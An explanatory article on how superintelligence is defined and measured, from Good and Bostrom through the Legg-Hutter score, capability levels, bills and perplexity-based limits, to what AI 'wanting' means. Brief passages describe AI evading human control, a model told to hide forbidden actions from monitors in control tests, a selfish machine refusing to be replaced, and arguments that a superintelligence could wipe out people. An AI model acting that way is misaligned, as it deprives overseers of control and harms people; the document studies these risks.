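# Defining superintelligence: capability, motivations, emotions and free will in debates about AI risk

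## What is meant by superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The word comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), where it matters because such a system might do things its makers could neither foresee nor stop. The standard definitions cover only ability, but people who worry about such a system, or who dismiss the worry, often also imagine a machine that wants something, resents or fears its makers, or decides for itself.

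### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave an early and much-quoted definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He favoured starting it, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

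The philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the idea from machines to intellects of any kind. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that proved theorems superbly but could not negotiate would therefore not qualify. Bostrom's definition is less demanding than Good's in one respect, because Good's covers all intellectual activities. A system that outdid everyone at everything except writing sonnets would fail Good's definition but probably meet Bostrom's.

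In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the term more briefly, as any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a chapter on using AI to augment human thinking, quotes this as a typical explanation of the term. Bostrom offered the definition tentatively. "Greatly" and "virtually all" are vague, and whether anyone can make them exact enough for measurement or regulation is a separate problem.

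Bostrom explicitly left open how a superintelligence is implemented and whether it has conscious experience. In 1998 he allowed for a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured brain tissue, and his *FAQ* (1998) adds a human brain with extra circuitry. The 2014 definition does not specify whether a superintelligence has "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels. Bostrom granted that whether it has experience might matter greatly for some moral questions, but he set the issue aside because his subject was what would bring superintelligence about and what would follow from it.

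Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a system would feel anything. This is a decision about the scope of the term and proves nothing about minds. The definition is compatible with the view that no system could surpass humans in social skill without feeling anything. If that view is correct, the link between skill and feeling is a discovery about superintelligence rather than part of the word's meaning.

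### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The 2014 book distinguishes three meanings of "greatly exceeds". *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of the original brain, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do about nine hundred years of uninterrupted thinking in an eight-hour working day.

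Running a mind faster might make it more intelligent, or it might only produce more of the same intelligence per hour. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that the two should be kept separate. He asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world could notice an explosion if everything around them sped up along with their thoughts. It is hard to see how they could. The emulation in Bostrom's example gains its advantage because the rest of the world stays slow.

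A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once, and MegaEarth's civilisation as a whole would qualify as a collective superintelligence.

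In the 1998 paper, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In the 2014 book, he allowed a loosely connected population to count if it was capable enough, and excluded existing institutions only because they were too weak. The 1998 definition also included wisdom. In the book, however, he was willing to call an organisation superintelligent if it could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, even if it neglected some catastrophic risk and collapsed.

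A commenter on the reading guide objected to MegaEarth on the grounds that Europe in 1700 had under 200 million people and produced Newton, while today's far larger number of scientists has not produced proportionally more Newtons. On this view, progress is limited by how science is organised, and adding people helps little. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier discoveries. Either way, the definition stands because it depends on performance, not headcount, but the objection weakens the assumption that a large enough population would meet it. The guide also questions whether the collective form has any advantage of its own. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

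The third form, *quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. There is no known example, so Bostrom explains it by analogy. Such a mind would surpass humans by at least as much as humans surpass chimpanzees or elephants. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and even trained chimpanzees do not acquire complex language or long-range planning. Running a chimpanzee's brain a million times faster would not give it human intellectual abilities. The difference lies in how the human brain is organised, and further differences of that kind might be possible.

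Bostrom argues that any of these systems could in time build the other two, so he treats them as equivalent over the long run. Even the distinction between one mind and many may be partly verbal. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which came three years before his definition, describes intelligent machines that exchange information so closely that whether they are one machine or several is "a matter of definition".

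### Narrow skill and general intelligence

All three forms are general, which separates them from machines that already beat people at particular tasks, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. Erler and Müller note that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which vastly surpasses humans in one area and is of no use outside it. Their examples are Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. They add that Deep Blue is the narrower of the two, so breadth is a matter of degree.

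Artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls between narrow systems and superintelligence, and is roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Without a qualifier, "superintelligence" means general superintelligence.

### What a chess engine can teach

A chess engine is a program that explores possible continuations of a game, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best prospects. It is very far from a general intellect, but it is a convenient example for explaining the other terms that the debate relies on.

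*Capability* means what a system can do when someone directs it at a task, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A strong chess engine on its beginner setting loses to children, but its capability is intact, as changing the setting would show. A spectator who had watched only the beginner games would badly underrate it.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, one traces the electrical states of the hardware using the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that the parts work. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which one ascribes goals (checkmate, winning pieces,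 defence) and information (the position on the board, perhaps the opponent's fondness for trading knights for bishops) to the computer, assumes that it is rational, and expects it to play the best move given those goals and that information. Much later writing on minds and machines has borrowed this idea.

Predicting a program's move by finding the best move fails if the program is flawed, if no single move is best, or if the person predicting is a weaker player who cannot find the best move. The weaker player can still predict who will win. Predictions about a superintelligence would often have to be similar, with some confidence about where its actions lead and very little about the actions themselves.

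Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether a chess computer really believes anything or wants to win. Calling something an intentional system means claiming that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the predictions are the same if they prefer to speak of an "information-store and goal-specifications". This intentional stance works whatever the computer is made of, whether or not it is conscious, and whether or not its operations are deterministic. A person can choose the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

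In writing about AI, the nearest everyday term is *agent*, meaning a system whose actions are well explained by goals together with beliefs about how to reach them. Dennett's own examples show when the word is useful. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, an observer can predict which way it will run by assuming that it likes cheese and fears cats. Predicting that a typewriter bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin doesn't require attributing goals to the typewriter. A chess engine counts as an agent within the game but hardly at all outside it, since it defends its king resourcefully but does nothing to stop its opponent from pulling out the plug. Dennett called the rationality of such a machine "pinched and artificial" for much this reason.

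An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because reaching it helps achieve something else. For a chess engine, checkmate is the final goal and winning pieces is instrumental, as indicated by the fact that it will give up its queen to force mate. The difference can be hard to detect from an agent's behaviour. An engine that scored positions by material alone would play much like an ordinary one for long stretches, until taking a piece conflicted with winning the game. Whether great intelligence favours some final goals over others is disputed; according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

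*Sentience* is the capacity for felt experience, including pleasure and suffering. When a chess engine loses its queen, its estimate of its prospects drops and its play changes, but this is no reason to think that the loss hurts. In 1962, Good considered the objection that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The first answer matters more for prediction because it implies that goal-directed behaviour does not require feeling. The second concerns whether machines could feel, and a missile's flight path is not evidence for or against that.

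### From what it could do to what it would do

The definitions of superintelligence above all describe what a system could do, which is not enough to predict what it would do. Good's own argument has this gap. An ultraintelligent machine *could* design a better machine, but an intelligence explosion begins only if it does. Good had noticed the problem in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a superior one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In the same essay, he expected intelligent machines to give useful political and economic advice if they were "properly 'motivated'". His 1965 paper includes another condition, which people who quote him often leave out, that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

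Good's definition doesn't mention selfishness, motivation or docility, but he had to bring them in as soon as he wanted to say what would happen. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar observation about Bostrom's three forms, which are ways for intelligence to be better, while systems might also differ in being goal-directed or reflexive, nice or nasty. Other people add emotions, or a will that is free to refuse its instructions. A system might have one of these traits without the others. The question is which of them, added to great capability, would change what anyone should expect the system to do.

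## Can superintelligence be defined precisely enough to measure or regulate?

Machine intelligence has an exact definition, but nobody can compute the quantity it defines. The definitions people could apply in practice compare a system with humans, and the result depends on which humans, which tasks, and what help the humans get. Regulators also need to judge a system's capability before it is finished, and none of these comparisons lets them do that.

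### The Legg-Hutter measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to define intelligence as an agent's average success across every task that a computer could in principle simulate. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. An environment is a small world with a task built in, which answers the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

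Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits and weights of 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A expects rewards of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475. Agent B expects 0.6 and 1.0, so it scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.425. A counts as more intelligent, although B does perfectly in the complex environment and A mostly fails there. If each environment had a weight of 1/2, B would score 0.8 and A would score 0.55.

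The weights have to shrink in some way, because an infinite sum of equally weighted tasks would have no finite value. Favouring simple environments also matches the scientific habit of preferring simple hypotheses. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language where the first environment took 3 bits to describe and the second took 1 bit, B would win by 0.575 to 0.2125. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant, since translating between languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but they concede that it may matter in practice. The weights also shrink very fast. A task that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe, or about 125 characters of text, has a weight of roughly 1 in 10^301, so no single task of ordinary human interest could noticeably change the total.

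The score is impossible to compute because there are infinitely many environments to try, and nobody can in general establish the complexity of any one of them. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest that reproduces an environment, an evaluator would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. An evaluator who finds a shorter program can lower the estimate, but usually can't know whether a still shorter one exists.

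The measure also assumes an agent that receives reward from its environment, and it scores how well the agent collects that reward. It therefore measures capability, not what the agent would pursue if nobody had set it a task. A program that only answers questions has no score until someone decides which of its outputs count as actions and how to reward them.

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It first treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each a prior weight that shrinks with complexity in the same way. In the two-environment example, it would initially treat the simple one as four times as likely as the complex one. It then drops or downgrades hypotheses as observations come in, and picks the action with the best expected total reward, looking ahead over many steps. It explores only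 when doing so raises that expected total. AIXI is the best agent on average across environments, but a specialised system can beat it on a particular benchmark.

Like the score itself, AIXI cannot be computed. It also considers only computable environments, so it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe a recent extension of the theory that deals with this limitation, as well as programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. The simplest of these programs need enormous increases in computing power for small gains.

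Even *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explicitly describes its use of the score as "not literal". The paper uses the score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AIXI at the far end, so that researchers can discuss the range between AGI and superintelligence without fixing exact thresholds. That is reasonable for research, but a law that forbids systems above a certain level needs a threshold. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) make the related criticism that the measure is powerful for building theory but leaves out the resource limits and institutions under which any actual system would work.

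### Ten years, tens of thousands of experts

For practical purposes, Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with people. An AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This is much more demanding than Bostrom's definition, which doesn't mention groups. Genewein and colleagues chose it partly to avoid having to define where an individual ends and a collective begins, since a single ASI might run as millions of simultaneous copies.

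Comparing an ASI with humans is difficult because humans can do more with textbooks, computers and other technology than without them. In the extreme case, a group could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the technology the humans can use. Their ASI must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology available in 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster. For a group of twenty thousand, the system would have to beat 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

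Nobody can run that comparison, because no funder would pay for the human side of it and experts in 2026 cannot unlearn what they have learned since 2010. An evaluator could only test whether the system solves problems that large research fields have already worked on for decades without success. Mathematics and parts of biology have many such problems. They are harder to find in a field like diplomacy, where nobody can tell afterwards whether a better negotiator would have got a deal.

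Genewein and colleagues also considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They regard this as a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, because people might still improve a powerful AI's results long after the AI had overtaken people working without it. They rejected the definition mainly because its name could be misleading. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

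The rejected definition is easier to test in one respect, because both sides of the comparison already exist. An evaluator could give the same tasks to the system alone and to the system with a team of experts. The tasks would have to be very broad for the result to mean much, since a pocket calculator would pass on multiplication. Equal scores could also have a mundane cause, such as that the team had no time to learn how to use the system or that the system did not use the team's advice.

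OpenAI has used wording that falls between the two. An article carried by europe.pub quotes the company on AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". The meaning depends on which AI assists the humans. If it is the same system, they could match it by submitting its answers, so it could outperform them only when their involvement made the results worse. If it is the previous year's system, the threshold changes every year.

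### Levels of performance

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a graded scale in *Levels of AGI* (posted in 2023, published in 2024). They rate systems on performance and generality, so each level has a narrow and a general form, and they grade autonomy separately.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
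| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

In this scheme, a superintelligence is a general system at level 5. The paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals of the time at level 1 and listed no general systems at higher levels. Deep Blue reaches only level 4, although Erler and Müller count it as a domain-specific superintelligence.

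Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with level 2 but describe it as "median human-level", which is not quite the same, because the median adult cannot translate Portuguese or read an X-ray. A system could match that person and still fall well short of the median translator or radiologist. The two papers differ far more at the top of the scale, where level 5 requires a system to beat every individual and the ASI bar requires it to beat an organisation.

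Percentiles can at least be measured. An evaluator can recruit a few hundred radiologists, give them and the system the same images, and report where the system ranks. Combining such results across tasks is harder. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on seven tasks out of ten but does worse than an unskilled person on the other three. It is a Virtuoso if the rule is "most tasks", but not even Emerging if the rule is "all of them". Fletcher and Khan similarly say that the scale leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample generality.

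### The record of late 2026

Real systems are not far from the imaginary one. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the result threw the mathematical world into disarray. Genewein and colleagues list other feats from 2026, including a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. But they also find that current models are clearly weak at continual learning, handling very long contexts and robust planning.

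Claude isn't superintelligent under the DeepMind definition, because its abilities are too uneven. It is less clear whether the proof meets the bar for that one task. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so it is a fair guess that twenty thousand of them with 2010 technology would have failed in ten years, but no such group ever worked on it together. Alpöge also worked on the proof. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he is quoted as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". To apply the human obsolescence definition, one would need to know whether Claude could have found the proof without him.

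By the levels that Morris and colleagues define, the same models could plausibly be superhuman at parts of mathematics and much lower overall, depending on the rule for combining tasks. The Legg-Hutter score can't be used to rate them at all, partly because nobody can compute it. Another reason is that AIXI is a learning algorithm, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so the proper comparison is with the procedure for training a language model rather than the trained model. A model already trained on much of the internet has a head start that the score doesn't account for.

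A proof is also an unusually clear success, because a computer can check each step. Fletcher and Khan argue that benchmarks mostly reward well-specified tasks like this, whereas people often show intelligence when goals conflict and the rules are vague. They mention François Chollet's objection that developers can "buy" high performance on a task with enough data and tuning. That objection doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis well, since nobody had a proof to train on. It is stronger against exam-style benchmarks, which a regulator would probably have to rely on for most subjects.

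### Pledges, contracts and bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and relies on similarly imprecise terms, such as "significantly" and "essentially all".

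An evaluator could roughly test a finished system against this wording by comparing its performance with that of the best available people on a long list of tasks. A high score would still leave room for argument about "significantly" and "essentially", but one clear failure in an important area might show that the system doesn't meet the definition. However, the statement calls for a ban on *development*. If the test needs a finished system, the ban will already have failed by the time anyone can run the test. An agency enforcing the ban would have to forecast which training runs might produce a superintelligence, and the definition doesn't help with that.

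The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines an artificial superintelligence as a system with three characteristics. It can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives. It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. And it can potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to have these characteristics.

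The bill's definition requires less intelligence than Bostrom's, since "match" and "most domains" describe something nearer to AGI, but it includes autonomy and broad objectives, which his leaves out. A system that answered every question better than any human without ever acting on its own would meet Bostrom's definition, but would meet the bill's only if it could easily be turned into an agent. Evaluators can test long autonomous operation by giving a system a week-long project and watching, and they can sample its performance across domains. But "potentially" and "plausibly" in the clause about getting around human control require a judgement about what might happen, and two competent evaluators could disagree after seeing the same results.

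The bill bases developers' main duties on a simpler test, whether they trained a system with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same number. An inspector can estimate the number of operations from how many chips were used and how long they ran, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the threshold goes out of date as a measure of capability because training algorithms improve, by about threefold a year according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, a system that needed 10^26 operations in one year would need about an eightieth of that four years later, far below the threshold.

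Contracts offer another way to make a definition precise. Fletcher and Khan discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check most of that, though Fletcher and Khan question which profits count as the AI's own. But a company could earn the money with a mediocre system and good marketing, or build an AGI and lose money on it. Fletcher and Khan add that attaching contractual consequences to the term gives the parties a reason to delay declaring AGI or to keep their descriptions vague, and that the agreement came to require independent experts to verify any declaration. A regulator who attached a heavy burden to "superintelligence" could expect similar delay and vagueness from every developer.

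### When every AI is a superintelligence

The word also acquired a much looser sense in autumn 2026, when an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the US government's usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Existing legal definitions stay as they were until there is a new one, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey). In early December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quoted Donald Trump's explanation, "It's not artificial, it's super", and found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

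Several companies made the same change. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) cites a Yahoo Finance post about the three companies' October earnings releases. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* cites a CNBC report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX made it too on their calls with investors, and objects that calling something "super" doesn't make it so. 24/7 Wall St. argues that the companies were preparing to justify their next round of spending. That may be right, but its only evidence is that the changes came in the same week. The executive order three weeks earlier would explain them at least as well.

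In this sense the word sets no threshold. An agency could decide whether something is a "super intelligence" by deciding whether it is AI, and a spam filter would qualify. Because the word also has a stricter sense, a statute that restricted superintelligence without defining it might apply to nothing yet built or to most software sold in the country, depending on how a court read it. Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever first proposed special oversight for superintelligence in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning that applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar" would dilute that oversight. They did not say how to tell whether a system had reached the bar.

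### Limits "relative to people"

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman, its president, returned to the subject on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives the aim of keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) sets out the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first is that there should be limits on the gap between superintelligence and people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

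Constantin also reports that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that borrows the essay's title, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This seems fair about the first principle, which a regulator could not enforce without a specific number, but it is a little harsh on the second, since a company could be required to demonstrate safeguards even without an agreed limit.

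The DeepMind definition by Genewein and colleagues keeps the human baseline fixed by holding human technology at its 2010 level. Under Altman and Brockman's first principle, the limit instead rises as people become more capable. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, each better model raises the human level and therefore the permitted level of the next model. The proposal would need a rule about which tools count toward human capability.

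To measure progress, the essay favours *perplexity*, which it calls OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

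In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly make use of the resulting intelligence. If so, prediction quality should track the underlying ability better than any list of tasks would. He published OpenAI's own scores and proposed that developers compare their models' prediction scores and use them to inform shared safety standards.

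*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses those figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to drop by 2% a year and now drops by 14%. A regulator could have detected a change around February 2026 from this series alone, but not from most definitions of superintelligence.

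However, the proposed limits are supposed to be relative to people, and perplexity has no obvious human equivalent. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI had passed humans before ChatGPT existed. A perplexity threshold would therefore have to be based on experience of what models at each level can do, and somebody would still have to choose which tasks to test.

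Comparing companies' models is also difficult because outsiders cannot repeat a test on OpenAI's private code. Different models also split text into tokens differently, so an evaluator would have to convert the scores to a common unit such as bits per character. A regulator could deal with both problems by keeping its own secret sample of text, provided that no developer had trained on it. But the scores measure the base model, before developers train it further and give it tools. Two products built on equally good predictors might have very different abilities.

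Constantin reports that the essay's first proposed threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, rather than on a score. Evaluators can partly test this, for instance by telling a model to hide a forbidden action among ordinary work and counting how often the monitors catch it. The result would apply only to the tricks the evaluators had thought to try.

On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. According to Landymore, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. An inspector with access to the company's records could verify either commitment by checking the dates, without a definition of superintelligence. These rules slow development but don't limit how capable the resulting systems may become.

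## What would it mean for an AI to have motivations of its own?

Both "motivations" and "own" are ambiguous in the phrase "motivations of its own". A motivation can be a pattern in what a system does, an internal cause of that pattern, or something the system feels. It can be the system's "own" because of where it came from or how persistent it is. There is no standard list of these meanings, and most writers on AI use only one or two of them.

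### What counts as wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would want things incompatible with human needs and be able to wipe people out. The book's online supplement defines wanting by behaviour rather than by an inner life. According to its *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI that wants something will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change.

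Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, starts with a rock rolling downhill, which doesn't want to reach the bottom. If it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, Yudkowsky and Soares would start to say that it did. A thermostat holds a house between 70°F and 74°F in all sorts of weather, which is a little like wanting, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and leave it outside while she inspected the burrow. Each of the forty times he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. A wasp from another colony skipped the inspection after two or three rounds. That wasp's behaviour is more like wanting, because she found a new way to the same result when the old one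 failed.

Stuart Armstrong uses a similar informal test in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as a goal. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define agency in much the same way to avoid assuming anything about mental states.

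Behavioural tests struggle to identify a system's goal when several goals would produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a formal test by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well the assumption that it pursues a given goal predicts its choices. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores highly for the goal of getting cheese. But if the maze instead contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering at random works as well as any plan, so nobody can tell from the mouse's path whether it was after the black hole. Even with cheese, the mouse might want that particular piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a high score shows only how well a formal model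 fits the system.

Dennett would probably not have objected, since his intentional stance requires only a description that predicts well. But descriptions that fit behavior equally well so far can predict different behavior in new situations. If someone replaces the cheese with a biscuit, a hungry mouse will still come, but a mouse that wants only cheese won't.

One way to choose between such descriptions is to look inside the system for the cause of its behaviour. This is easy with a thermostat, because turning the dial changes the temperature at which the house settles, but a language model has no labelled dial. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. They then trained separate classifiers to reconstruct the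 maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry, but on average they put the goal less than two squares from its true position. About 58% of the model's mistakes in the real maze would have been correct moves on the reconstructed map. An observer who saw only the moves might have thought the model wasn't trying to reach the goal, when it was often heading for it using an inaccurate internal map.

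Arghal and colleagues could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its activity at a single layer, and altering every layer at once worked only at certain points in the text. They had found information about the goal in the model but had not shown exactly how it affected the model's moves. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have desires.

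Wanting can also be a feeling, like a craving for coffee. On one view of desire, something that cannot feel pleasure or displeasure doesn't really want anything, however well it steers toward a goal. People can feel a want without acting on it, as when a former smoker craves cigarettes for years and never lights one. Chess engines seem to do the reverse, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by steering toward a win without feeling any desire for it.

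The different senses of "wanting" are easily confused. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes to it the view that AI has no wants or desires of its own but that people can reason as though it did. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious, saying that an AI may or may not have humanlike feelings and that they do not mean such feelings by "wanting".

### Where a goal comes from

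The simplest source of a goal is an instruction. Arghal and colleagues told their model to reach the goal square, and they could have given it another goal with a different instruction. A comment on the essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* suggests testing whether a system has any goal beyond its instructions by asking it which action would maximise X, then which would maximise Y. If it simply answers both questions, it need not want X or Y. If it keeps steering towards the same outcome whatever it is asked, that outcome is a better candidate for a goal of its own.

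The maze model did show a preference that was not in its instructions. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In another maze, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

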